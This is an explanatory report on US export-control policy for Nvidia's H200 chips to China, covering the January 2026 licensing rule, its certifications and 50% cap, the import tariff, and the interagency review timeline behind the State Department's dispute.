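# The State Department's push for tougher conditions on Nvidia H200 licenses for China

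## What the H200 is and how its sale to China came to need a license

The H200 is a chip that the American company Nvidia designs for data centers, where thousands of them work together to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Nvidia needs a US government license to sell it to China, and until January 2026 an application was almost certain to be denied. On 8 December 2025, President Donald Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the chip. Government officials then disagreed about what conditions the licenses should carry.

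### The chip

Nvidia released the H200 in 2024 as the best chip of its Hopper generation. By the time of Trump's announcement, the company's leading products belonged to the next generation, Blackwell, and another, Rubin, was coming. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 from 2022 but more and faster memory. Nvidia lists 141 gigabytes, with a transfer rate of 4.8 terabytes per second. The extra memory helps most with running a finished model, which is called inference. Training a new model depends more on how fast the chip calculates.

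For calculating speed, US export rules use a measure with the name total processing performance (TPP). One takes the number of operations the chip can do per second, in trillions, and multiplies it by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. A chip gets through short, imprecise numbers faster than long ones, and the multiplication puts both on one scale. The H200 does 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, by the figures in the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. (Nvidia's product page lists twice that speed, because it counts a shortcut in which the chip skips over zeros. TPP leaves the shortcut out.)

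The H20, a weakened Hopper chip that Nvidia built for the Chinese market, performs 296 trillion operations per second at the same precision, for a TPP of 2,368. The H200 is about 6.7 times as fast. Chris McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, *China's AI Chip Deficit*, puts the H200 at nine times the level that US rules let companies sell to China freely.

Estimates of how far the H200 trails Blackwell vary. A Blackwell chip is roughly two and a half times as fast on 8-bit numbers, while Nvidia's marketing claims a thirtyfold advantage in inference. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that warned against large H200 sales, attributed a factor of 2 in Nvidia's figure to 4-bit arithmetic that AI companies were not yet using at scale, 3.5 to a network setup that favored Blackwell, and 2.5 to ignoring the H200's lower price. Without these factors, Blackwell's inference performance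 per dollar is about 1.7 times the H200's. The institute acknowledges that the gap widens to between 2.5 and 5 times for large models on ordinary H200 networks, and it expected 4-bit arithmetic to matter more over time. For training, it estimated that a Chinese company could match an American Blackwell cluster with H200s at about 50% extra cost. These rough estimates help explain why selling a chip one generation old was still contentious in Washington.

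### Licenses and the two ways of reviewing them

An export license is the government's permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues these licenses for goods with both civilian and military uses. Jeffrey Kessler runs BIS as under secretary and reports to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. BIS applies the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which get their legal authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations also apply to many goods made abroad with American content or technology, so they can cover a chip that the manufacturer TSMC makes for Nvidia in Taiwan.

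The departments of State, Defense and Energy review license applications alongside BIS. Each may recommend approval, denial, or approval with conditions that the exporter or customer must follow. The State Department, under Secretary Marco Rubio, makes its recommendations on H200 licenses through this process.

For each kind of export, the regulations also set a review policy, which is the reviewers' starting point. Under a presumption of denial, reviewers start out expecting to refuse the license. Some lawyers regard that as "effectively barring" the export, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). Under case-by-case review, they start with no presumption and judge the transaction on its merits. A BIS official described case-by-case review at a conference in March 2025, after the bureau had made the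 same switch from presumption of denial for some space launch exports. "It's not an automatic approval," the official said, as quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *US Has Removed Big Barrier to Space Launch Vehicle Exports, Official Says* (2025). Reviewers would look at the specific deal and ask questions such as whether the technology could end up in a military program.

The departments also have more to argue about when the policy allows approvals, because the license conditions may determine whether a sale is worth making. The wording of those conditions hardly matters when everyone expects a refusal.

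### From the first controls to the H20

The H200 has needed a license for China since Nvidia released it, because it exceeds limits set before its release. In October 2022, under President Joe Biden, BIS cut off exports to China of AI chips as capable as Nvidia's A100, which was released in 2020. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes what followed. Nvidia made two chips for China, the A800 and H800, by slowing the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 BIS closed that gap by basing its limits on a chip's total processing performance and performance density. Nvidia then released the H20, which processed slowly enough to meet the new limits but kept fast memory.

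In April 2025 the Trump administration also stopped sales of the H20 to China by telling Nvidia that it needed a license. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes how Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied hard against the decision, with meetings at the White House and in Beijing. The administration reversed itself in July, and in August BIS approved sales of the H20 and a comparable chip from Nvidia's rival AMD, on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds.

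China's government then reportedly told its technology companies not to buy the H20. Critics of the American controls argue that cutting Chinese firms off from Nvidia's technology will force them to innovate, which will benefit Beijing in the long run. Butler, in *President Trump again eases restrictions on H200 chip exports to China*, suggests that China's government ordered the boycott because it understood that logic. McGuire thinks the refusal was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to obtain a better chip. The evidence fits either reading. The episode does show that a chip can go unsold even after American approval, and that by the summer of 2025 the administration was willing to charge for its permission. Both issues arose again with the H200.

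### The announcement of December 2025

In late November Lutnick said that the decision on the H200 lay with the president (Williams, *Trump Says U.S. Will Permit Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). Two weeks later Trump announced on his social network, Truth Social, that Nvidia could ship the H200 to "approved customers in China, and other Countries", under conditions that would protect national security (Trump, 2025, *Donald J. Trump Truth Social Post 04:29 PM EST 12/08/25*). He wrote that President Xi Jinping had "responded positively". The same approach would apply to AMD, Intel and other American chip companies. The deal excluded Blackwell and Rubin.

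The post left out how many chips could be shipped, who would count as an approved customer and what the conditions were. *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (Pakistan Today, 2025) cites an unnamed person familiar with the matter, who said officials saw the H200 as a compromise between selling China the newest chips and selling it none. According to this person, officials believed that selling none would help the Chinese company Huawei sell its own chips.

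McGuire disputes the premise about Huawei. Even if Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimates, its output would have about 5% of the total computing power of Nvidia's. Three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. The comparison of output is strong because it holds even on assumptions that favor Huawei, but the second estimate depends on McGuire's assumption that three million chips would be sold. Butler cites a Reuters report from late December that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s for 2026, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock. So there was demand, and the effect on China would depend on how many chips the licenses allowed and who could receive them.

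The president's post could not itself amend the regulation, so BIS issued a rule on 13 January 2026 that moved the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, provided the exporter could certify certain facts about supply, customers and testing. In the press release for the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Kessler said selling the H200 "under controlled conditions will strengthen the American technology ecosystem."

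### How the government collects its 25%

Trump also wrote in his post that "$25%" would go to the United States. A White House official confirmed that this meant 25%, up from 15% in August, according to ARY News' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says*. Trump did not say in the post what the 25% would apply to. He settled this on 14 January 2026, the day after BIS issued its rule, by signing a proclamation that put a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026) gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples.

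A tariff applies only to imports, so the chips must enter the United States before going to China. The finished chips travel there from Taiwan, the importer pays 25% of their value, and an independent U.S. laboratory tests them before they can leave for China. Nvidia cannot avoid the tariff by shipping straight from Taiwan, because the more lenient review in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers only exports from the United States. Shipments to China from anywhere else still face a presumption of denial. Importers can often get duties back when they re-export goods, a refund called drawback, but the proclamation rules it out here, as the accounting firm EY (2026) notes.

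The tariff is narrow. It covers chips in two performance bands, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). The first band, which includes the H200, runs from a TPP of 14,000 to 17,500, with memory bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes per second. The second includes the MI325X, which has a TPP of 20,800 by the calculation in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China*. Chips for American data centers, research, startups, public agencies and several other domestic uses are exempt.

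The reason for this roundabout approach is probably legal. A charge on the sale to China would conflict with the Constitution, which says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State". A charge for the license would conflict with the Export Control Reform Act, which forbids any fee "in connection with" an application for an export license. The 15% arrangement of August had already drawn both objections. An import tariff rests on a different law, Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. In February 2026, the Supreme Court observed that Section 232 does authorize duties, while ruling that another statute gave the president no power to impose tariffs.

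It is unsettled whether routing the chips through the United States and charging a tariff solves the legal problem. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, calls the tariff's basis in Section 232 debatable because a duty that exempts nearly all chips staying in the country looks like a charge for export permission and has little to do with reducing imports. The ban on license fees may also cover charges imposed under another law. Defenders can reply that the tariff might still apply to some chips for domestic use, and that an H200 made in the United States could go to China without incurring it. The second argument is weak as long as the chips come from Taiwan. No court appears to have interpreted the fee ban, so the service's lawyers make no prediction.

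The US government collects its 25% only when chips enter the United States on their way to China, and Nvidia has little reason to send them that way before it has a license it can use.

### The dispute of February 2026

On 3 February 2026, eight weeks after Trump's announcement, the Financial Times reported that no sales had gone ahead. The Commerce Department had finished its analysis of the H200 licenses, the newspaper said, but the State Department was pressing for tougher restrictions. On 24 February, David Peters, the Commerce Department's assistant secretary for export enforcement, testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

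## What an exporter had to certify under the January 2026 rule

To get case-by-case review for an H200 sale to China, an exporter had to give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) nine certifications about the chip, the American market and the Chinese customer. Without them, the application stayed under a presumption of denial. BIS issued these terms as a final rule, with no public comment period beforehand, and they took effect on 15 January 2026. BIS expected the rule to add about 100 license applications a year.

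In the preamble to the H200 rule, the agency explains what it is doing, but only the amendments to the regulation that follow bind the exporter. The two parts differ in several places, which affects how much a reviewer can say the rule already requires. The nine certifications are in the amendments, in paragraph (dd) of a supplement to the EAR. CustomsMobile, a website that republishes trade regulations, still showed the same wording when it last checked for updates on 26 August 2026.

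### Which chips and buyers qualify

A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total DRAM bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. DRAM holds the data a chip is working on, and bandwidth is how much data can move between the two each second. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, about three quarters of each limit. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of 20,800, just under the limit.

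Nvidia's Blackwell chips fail the test for total processing performance (TPP). *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a later report from the Institute for Progress, lists the B200 at about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 36,000. The regulation joins this test and the memory bandwidth test with "and", so a chip has to pass both. *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, a critical analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, instead joins them with "or", which would allow a very fast chip with slow memory.

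In the preamble, BIS adds that the chip must have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, but the amended regulation does not include this requirement. The regulation limits exports to half of what American customers have received, so a chip that Nvidia designed only for China would have an allowance of zero. It is less clear whether a chip that went on sale in America after January 2026 would qualify, because the preamble excludes it and the regulation does not.

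The presumption of denial still applies to shipments from third countries and to transfers within China. A Chinese buyer that wanted to resell its H200s to another Chinese company would therefore need a license that BIS expects to refuse. The presumption also still applies to other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran.

Chinese-owned companies outside China are excluded too. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives the example of a customer in Singapore with a Chinese parent, for which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would still presume denial. Such companies have needed a license since November 2023, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. In guidance of 31 May, BIS (2026) told exporters that this requirement still applied, even though the bureau had stopped enforcing a later Biden-era chip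 rule.

CFR sees both a benefit and a drawback in this exclusion. It stops Chinese companies from using American chips to compete with American cloud providers in other countries, but it also means that every licensed chip ends up inside China. The January rule did not cover Chinese companies that rent computing power from foreign-owned data centers abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed those ten months later. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts chip exports to overseas data centers that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, and it took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

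### Supply for American customers

In the first certification, the exporter states how many units of the chip have gone to commercial customers for use in the United States, gives five technical specifications, and explains any change in them since launch.

The second is much harder to make credibly. The exporter certifies, with supporting data, that it will not fill a Chinese order if that would cause "any delay" to an American one, allowing for normal lead times. It also certifies that making chips for China will not take foundry capacity away from similar or better chips for American users. (A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs.)

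Both promises reach well beyond the H200. The promise about delays covers all the exporter's chips made with advanced manufacturing processes, and IFP points out that BIS's definition includes gaming and server processors. The promise about foundries concerns capacity worldwide, much of which Nvidia cannot observe. But both protect only chips for use in the United States. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) notes in *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) that customers in allied countries get no such protection.

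Whether Nvidia could truthfully certify all this depends on which H200s it meant to sell. It had the reported stock of 700,000 to draw on, and new sales had collapsed. The think tank IFP counts 791,000 H100s and H200s sold in the third quarter of 2024 and only 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. IFP found weak public evidence that selling the existing stock to China would leave American buyers short. But Chinese buyers were reportedly offered the chip at about $27,000, against $30,000 to $34,000 on American online markets. An American company might want H200s at the Chinese price, although large buyers often negotiate discounts and may already pay less.

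Newly made H200s, however, use memory that could go into better chips. An H200 needs six stacks of this memory and a B200 needs eight, so if the supply of stacks is fixed, making 100,000 H200s for China means making 75,000 fewer B200s. A B200 performs 4,500 trillion operations per second and an H200 performs 1,979 trillion. For each H200 exported, the United States therefore gives up 3,375 trillion operations per second (0.75 × 4,500), which is 1.7 times what China gains.

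This is a worst case because it assumes that suppliers can't make more memory and that every stack would otherwise go into a B200 for an American customer. But there is good evidence for some loss. All three major memory makers had sold out their production for 2026, and Nvidia reportedly moved capacity from H200s to its newer Rubin chips that March.

BIS did not say how it would decide whether a sale diverts chips or capacity. CFR concludes that the rule would probably block most or all exports if officials applied it faithfully, and would address none of the original concerns if they applied it loosely. In *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy doubts that BIS could check the claim about foundry capacity without seeing the foundries' order books. An American customer whose order is delayed can complain, but a foundry has no reason to report how it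 divides its capacity.

IFP is more optimistic that BIS could check certifications. BIS reserved the right to confirm them by "any methods it deems appropriate", and the think tank lists questions the bureau could ask TSMC and the memory makers directly. That would work only if those companies answered, which the rule does not require. Two reviewers could also reasonably disagree about whether the same certification was good enough.

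### The 50% limit

The third certification caps the quantity exported. For the chip in the application, the aggregate computing power (measured in TPP) exported to China or Macau may be no more than 50% of the aggregate shipped to customers for use in the United States between the chip's launch and the date of the application.

Nvidia does not publish the number of H200s it has sold in the United States, so outsiders have to estimate it. CNAS starts from the research group Epoch AI's figure of 4.3 million H100s and H200s sold by the end of 2025, and judges that two million of them were H200s. It assumes that 85% of those, or 1.7 million, went to American customers. The calculation then runs:

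- US total: 1,700,000 × 15,832 = about 26.9 billion TPP
- Half of that: about 13.5 billion TPP
- In H200s: 13.5 billion ÷ 15,832 = about 850,000 chips

Other estimates differ mainly in how many of the chips they place in the United States.

| Estimate | H200s sold | Share in the US | Limit for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP | about 2.1 million | 75% | 787,500 |
| CNAS | 2 million | 85% | 850,000 |
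| CFR | about 2 million in the US alone | not needed | about 1 million |

Roughly 75% of all the world's AI computing power is American. CNAS gets its 85% by leaving China out of the total, which seems the better method here because H200 sales to China had been almost entirely barred. CFR's figure is probably too high, because its number for American sales is about the same as CNAS's number for Nvidia's worldwide sales.

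A limit of 850,000 chips is less than half of the two million that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered, but about twice what CNAS estimates China itself would make in 2026 (the equivalent of 390,000 H200s). The production estimate is the less certain number because it averages two forecasts that are far apart.

The limit also rises with American sales, because each new application counts shipments up to its date. Based on 2024 production, IAPS expected the limit to grow by 150,000 chips a quarter at first. Later sales figures make this unlikely. If Nvidia sold only 23,000 H100s and H200s worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, that quarter added fewer than 12,000 chips to the limit, even if all 23,000 were H200s for American customers.

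In the preamble, BIS instead describes the limit as a share of the "total product shipped", which means counting chips. Morgan Lewis reads the rule as allowing either units or performance, while Covington (2026) uses aggregate TPP, as the regulation does. For the H200 alone, the share is the same either way because every chip has a TPP of 15,832, which cancels out, as in the calculation above.

The two methods would give different answers if an exporter could pool chips of different speeds. Suppose a company had shipped 100,000 chips with a TPP of 16,000 each in the United States and wanted to sell China a version at half the speed. It could export 50,000 of them if the limit were counted in units, or 100,000 if it were counted in TPP. The regulation probably prevents such pooling, because it compares only "the same" chips and identifies them by their specifications, which would make the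 slower version a separate product.

A bigger uncertainty is that the regulation does not explicitly specify whether the 50% limit applies to each license or to all licenses together. Covington describes it as covering chips "exported under the license". If BIS read it that way, each license could allow the full 50%. But the preamble refers to "aggregate shipments" to China and Macau, which suggests a running total across licenses, and the cap would achieve little otherwise.

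### Who may use the chips

Five of the nine certifications concern the customer. The exporter must certify that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence users, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. No party to the sale may be on the Entity List or under certain Treasury sanctions. The exporter must also certify that none of these barred users will get remote access to the chips. Morgan Lewis considers the remote-access condition a significant departure, because BIS had long held that access to a cloud service is not in itself an export.

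A buyer's signature alone does not satisfy this part. Many of the underlying prohibitions apply when a company has "knowledge" of a violation, which the regulations define to include awareness that a violation is highly probable. Morgan Lewis warns that in recent enforcement cases, a buyer's own assurances carried little weight when other evidence contradicted them.

It can also be unclear who is barred. CFR considers the cloud and gaming company Tencent a likely buyer and says the Defense Department identifies it as a "Chinese Military Company". But the certification does not refer to the Defense Department's list, so a reviewer would have to decide whether Tencent meets the separate definition of a military end user in the export regulations.

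For the fifth certification, which covers Know Your Customer (KYC) checks, the exporter obtains the ultimate consignee's description of its procedures for keeping barred users from reaching the chips remotely, and passes it on to BIS. The sixth is a list of intended remote users who would rent computing power on the chips. It covers users located or headquartered in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, and users whose ultimate parent company is there. A large Chinese cloud provider would therefore have to name its intended Chinese customers before it had the chips.

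The seventh applies if the buyer or end user rents out computing power. The exporter must then verify that the company complies with the ban on military and listed users, will not give such users remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips, and will not transfer model weights to anyone whom the license does not disclose, unless BIS authorizes the transfer. Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model on other computers, so a ban on using the chips would do little if companies could transfer the weights freely.

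On a plain reading, a cloud company that trained a model on H200s and published it for anyone to download would break the promise about weights. A company that trained models for itself and rented nothing out could publish them, because it would not have to make that promise. BIS does not explain why the duty depends on renting.

The eighth certification is a description of physical security at the customer's site. As with the KYC procedures, the regulation sets no minimum.

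### Testing in an American laboratory

In the ninth certification, the exporter confirms that an independent laboratory will review every shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and do the testing there. It cannot be under Chinese control, hold a stake in any party to the sale, or gain anything from the export beyond its fee. The preamble allows the laboratory to test a representative sample that it chooses from each batch.

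The laboratory checks that the chips' processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and connection speed are no higher than the exporter stated. The exporter sends the results to BIS before shipping. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and an exporter using that laboratory loses case-by-case review until it finds another.

In its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security said the tests would verify a product's "performance and security", but the regulation covers only performance. Testing would catch an exporter that shipped a faster chip than the license allowed, which makes this one of the easier certifications to enforce, but it would not show who uses the chip in China.

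### What the rule leaves to the reviewers

An exporter that supplies all nine certifications is entitled to a review without a presumption of denial, but is not guaranteed a license. In the rule's preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls the policy "discretionary" and leaves it to BIS and the reviewing agencies to approve or deny each license. BIS will also review an application case by case if the exporter commits to submitting any missing certification before export, so reviewers may have to judge a sale without some of the evidence.

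The know-your-customer (KYC) certification leaves the most leeway. In the preamble, BIS expects the customer to use "rigorous" procedures, and expects the application to "clearly enumerate" them and stipulate that the customer will limit how others use its computers. The regulation itself requires only a description of the procedures. It does not specify whose identity the customer must check, what documents to request, how long to keep records, or whether anyone may inspect them. A short description of weak procedures would arguably satisfy the wording.

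The rule does not specify how strong the procedures for preventing prohibited use must be, but some summaries add a standard. Covington tells clients that the procedures must be "sufficiently robust." ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* stays closer to the text and lists only the duty to obtain and submit a description. Covington's advice is sensible for a company that wants its license approved, since reviewers can reject procedures they find weak.

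The government can also add license conditions that are not in the rule. In early March 2026, Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026) reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that officials had discussed limiting each Chinese company to 75,000 chips, including AMD's comparable chips. The January rule limits total sales but not sales per buyer. Under such a cap, it would take at least 12 companies to use up an allowance of 850,000 chips. The cap would matter a great deal to a company planning one very large data center.

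The government also has discretion, in principle, to approve a sale that exceeds the 50% limit, even under a presumption of denial. CNAS therefore regards the rule more as a statement of current policy than as a hard constraint.

An application could include every required certification and still be held up by the State Department. The rule requires the exporter to describe the customer's know-your-customer (KYC) procedures. The department could accept that description and still argue that the license should dictate what those procedures must be. The dispute with Nvidia arose over this point in February.

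## How the departments review an application and settle disagreements

The State Department could review H200 applications long before the January rule. *Administration of Export Controls* (Clinton, 1995), better known as Executive Order 12981, gave State, Defense and Energy the authority to review any export license application that the Commerce Department receives. It also set review deadlines and a series of appeals for settling disagreements. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 750*, the part of the EAR on processing applications, still contained the same steps on 1 March 2026.

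The review of the H200 applications also began before the rule. On 18 December 2025, the Reuters reporter Alper wrote in *US launches review of advanced Nvidia AI chip sales to China* that Commerce had sent applications to the three departments, citing five unnamed sources. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its rule almost four weeks later, so the rule did not bring in the other departments. BIS assumed they would be involved when it wrote the rule.

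Because the rule changed the standard of review, a State official who opposed a sale could no longer just point to the presumption of denial. The official needed an objection to that particular sale, such as a doubtful customer or weak checks on who uses the chips.

### Why State has a stake in a chip

Part 750 lists the main concerns of each department. Energy's main concern is nuclear nonproliferation. Defense looks at encryption and at items that BIS controls for national security and regional stability. State has the longest list, which includes national security, regional stability, nuclear and missile proliferation, terrorism, crime control and sanctions.

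The review policy for the H200 is in the "Regional stability" section of the EAR, which the January rule amended. That section deals with exports that could upset the military balance in a region, so the chip falls within the concerns of State and Defense. It is further from Energy's main subject, but the lists only describe what the departments usually care about, and all three can review any application. They can also tell BIS that they don't need to see applications of a certain type.

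State also chairs four specialist groups that advise on license applications. They cover missile technology, nuclear exports, chemical and biological weapons, and remote-sensing spacecraft. None specifically covers AI chips. The first three can review any item if its destination or user raises concerns in their field, but they probably would not review an H200 order from an ordinary cloud company.

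Commerce can impose a new license requirement alone, but State, Defense and Energy have a right to see the applications that follow. BIS can do this by privately notifying a company, in an "is-informed" letter, that it needs a license for something it could previously export freely. In July 2026, Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that these letters do not necessarily go through the same process as a license, according to S&P Global (2026). He was defending a letter, issued without review by other departments, that had restricted foreign access to two Anthropic AI models.

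### From filing to the president

BIS registers an application by entering it into its electronic system, then has nine days to check the paperwork and ask for anything missing. In that time it can approve the application, announce that it intends to deny it, or refer it to the other departments. BIS sends a referral to all of them at once, with its own recommendation and an analysis of the item, its intended use, the reliability of each party and any available intelligence. The Financial Times reported in February that Commerce had finished its analysis, but the departments could still disagree about the license after that stage.

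Each department has 30 days from the referral to make its recommendation. If it recommends denial, it must give its reasons and cite the statute and the regulation that support them. A department that does not deliver a reasoned recommendation in time counts as having no objection to BIS's decision.

This default makes approval easier than some critics assumed. A department can let a sale go ahead by staying silent for 30 days, and it does not have to certify that the export serves national security. In a longer version of the Reuters report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, McGuire could not "fathom" how the four departments "could certify" this. An unnamed administration official did promise in the same report that the review would be thorough and "not some perfunctory box we are checking".

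If the departments disagree, the application goes to the Operating Committee. Its members come from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and representatives of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Central Intelligence Agency attend without a vote. The applicant can present information in person. The committee's chair, whom the commerce secretary appoints, considers the recommendations and decides alone. The regulation allows 14 days for this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's web page *Operating Committee (OC)* describes the decision as coming "on average within 14 days", which suggests some take longer.

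A department that loses at this stage has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy. A Senate-confirmed official, or someone acting in such a post, must make the appeal in writing and again cite a statute and a regulation. The committee consists of assistant secretaries or their equivalents and decides by majority vote.

The next appeal goes to the Export Administration Review Board, which is made up of the department heads. Lutnick chairs it, and the other members are Rubio, for State, and the secretaries of defense and energy. Only a department head can bring a case to the board or appeal its majority vote to the president.

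| Step | Who acts | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check and refer the application | BIS | 9 | 9 |
| Make recommendations | State, Defense, Energy | 30 | 39 |
| Decide the dispute | Chair of the Operating Committee | 14 | 53 |
| Appeal | Senate-confirmed official | 5 | 58 |
| Vote | Advisory Committee on Export Policy | 11 | 69 |
| Appeal | Head of a department | 5 | 74 |
| Vote | Export Administration Review Board | 11 | 85 |
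| Appeal to the president | Head of a department | 5 | 90 |

The steps add up to exactly 90 days, the overall limit in both the executive order and the regulation. Within that time, the government must either resolve an application or refer it to the president, but neither text sets a deadline for the president or grants the exporter a license automatically if the departments run late. Clinton's order also expressly creates no right that a company could enforce in court.

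Most disputes need not reach the president, because a decision becomes final at any stage if nobody appeals within five days. The decision formally falls to Trump only if a department head appeals a dispute past the review board. Alper's December report for Reuters left out this condition, saying that the decision would fall to Trump if officials disagreed, and the version in The Standard said the final decision rested with Trump "under the regulations". Trump could also intervene informally at any time, since all four departments answer to him.

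Rubio could also bypass the lower committees. Under Clinton's order, the commerce secretary must bring an export license matter involving national security or another major policy issue to the review board if any board member asks. In such cases, however, the board only makes recommendations to the commerce secretary. The department heads would hear State's case sooner, but Commerce, which State was arguing against, would still make the decision.

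### What stops the clock

The 90-day limit excludes several kinds of delay, so an application can take much longer than 90 calendar days without breaking the rules.

For the H200, the most important exclusion from the review period is time spent negotiating with the applicant. This covers the time an exporter takes to answer BIS's questions, supply more information or respond to proposed license conditions. Part 750 puts these under the heading "Agreement by the applicant to the delay", and Clinton's order similarly excludes delays on which the commerce secretary and the applicant agree. State therefore cannot pause the review period simply by proposing a condition, because BIS has to take the condition to Nvidia and Nvidia has to agree to the delay. Nvidia could refuse, but it has good reason to keep negotiating because refusing would risk a denial.

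The regulation does not pause the deadlines if State and Commerce are still debating which conditions to offer Nvidia. The Operating Committee and the appeals exist to settle such disagreements.

A reviewing department can also gain time by asking for information. It has ten days after the referral to tell BIS what is missing, and the wait for an answer does not count toward its 30-day limit. If State asked on day 10 for a fuller account of a customer's KYC procedures and the answer came on day 30, State would have used only 10 of its 30 days under the regulation, and its recommendation would be due on day 50. Clinton's order instead starts the 30 days when the department has both the referral and all the information it needs, which would move the deadline to day 60. The order also lets the department ask again if it needs more after the first answer.

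The review clock also stops while the government checks on a buyer in person or through other official channels. BIS uses these pre-license checks to establish that the recipient is real and reliable, and to test the exporter's claims. If the buyer or its government prevents a check, BIS takes that into account in its decision. Beijing could weaken an application from a Chinese company by refusing to cooperate.

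If the U.S. government would otherwise reject an application, it may ask another country's government for assurances about how the buyer will use the item. The State Department has ten days to make the request, but the foreign government has no deadline to reply.

### Where the H200 applications stood on 3 February

Commerce normally keeps license applications confidential, so outsiders cannot tell where most H200 applications fall on this calendar. On 22 December 2025, two senior Democrats asked the department to disclose details of the reviews, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers want disclosure of license reviews for Nvidia H200 chip sales* (2025). Eleven months later, the House Foreign Affairs Committee announced in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) that its Republican chairman had used powers under the Export Control Reform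 Act to publish some information about Nvidia's and AMD's applications.

Nvidia applied on 19 December 2025 to export 445,000 H200s to Tencent, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). Reuters had reported the first referrals the day before, so this application must have been part of a later batch.

The date of the first referrals is less certain. Alper reported on 18 December that Commerce had already sent them, so they went out no later than that day. Trump announced the new policy on 8 December. If Commerce referred the applications that day, their deadlines would all fall ten days earlier than in the table below.

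A third possibility is that Nvidia filed again once the rule took effect on 15 January. Applications from December could not have included the nine required certifications, because BIS had not yet published them. BIS could have asked for the missing certifications and paused the clock until they arrived. But if BIS returned an incomplete application and Nvidia resubmitted it, the resubmission would count as a new application under the regulation, with a new 90-day clock.

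The table gives the deadline for each step in all three cases. These dates apply if everyone uses all the time allowed, BIS registers the application on the day it arrives, and nothing pauses the time limits.

| Deadline | Referred on 18 December | Filed on 19 December | Filed on 15 January |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS refers the application | 18 December | 28 December | 24 January |
| Departments recommend | 17 January | 27 January | 23 February |
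| Operating Committee chair decides | 31 January | 10 February | 9 March |
| Appeal to the advisory committee | 5 February | 15 February | 14 March |
| Advisory committee votes | 16 February | 26 February | 25 March |
| Appeal to the review board | 21 February | 3 March | 30 March |
| Review board votes | 4 March | 14 March | 10 April |
| Appeal to the president | 9 March | 19 March | 15 April |

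When the Financial Times published its report on 3 February, applications from the first group had been referred 47 days earlier. The Operating Committee's chair should have decided any dispute on them three days before the report, and a losing department had two days left to appeal. The Tencent application had been filed 46 days earlier. The departments' recommendations on it had been due a week before the report, and the chair had another week to decide. An application filed on 15 January was 19 days old, and State had 20 more days to make its recommendation.

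The review was slow, judging by the dates alone, but none of these cases had passed the 90-day limit by 3 February or by 24 February, when Peters testified that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China.

If the December applications were still active and nothing had stopped the clock, the 30-day deadline meant State had to deliver a reasoned recommendation in January or be treated as having no objection. Yet the Financial Times found State still pressing for tougher terms in February. There are four plausible explanations. State may have objected in time and taken the dispute to the Operating Committee. BIS may have stopped the clock to get more information or to negotiate with Nvidia. Nvidia may have filed new applications in January. Or the departments may have ignored the deadline, which they could do with little fear of a lawsuit. The published dates do not show which of these happened, and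 the explanation may differ between applications.

### State's leverage without a veto

Under the formal rules, State can object to a license, appeal when it loses, and press for conditions, but it has no veto. The Operating Committee's chair can approve a license against State's advice, and State must then win over other departments or the president.

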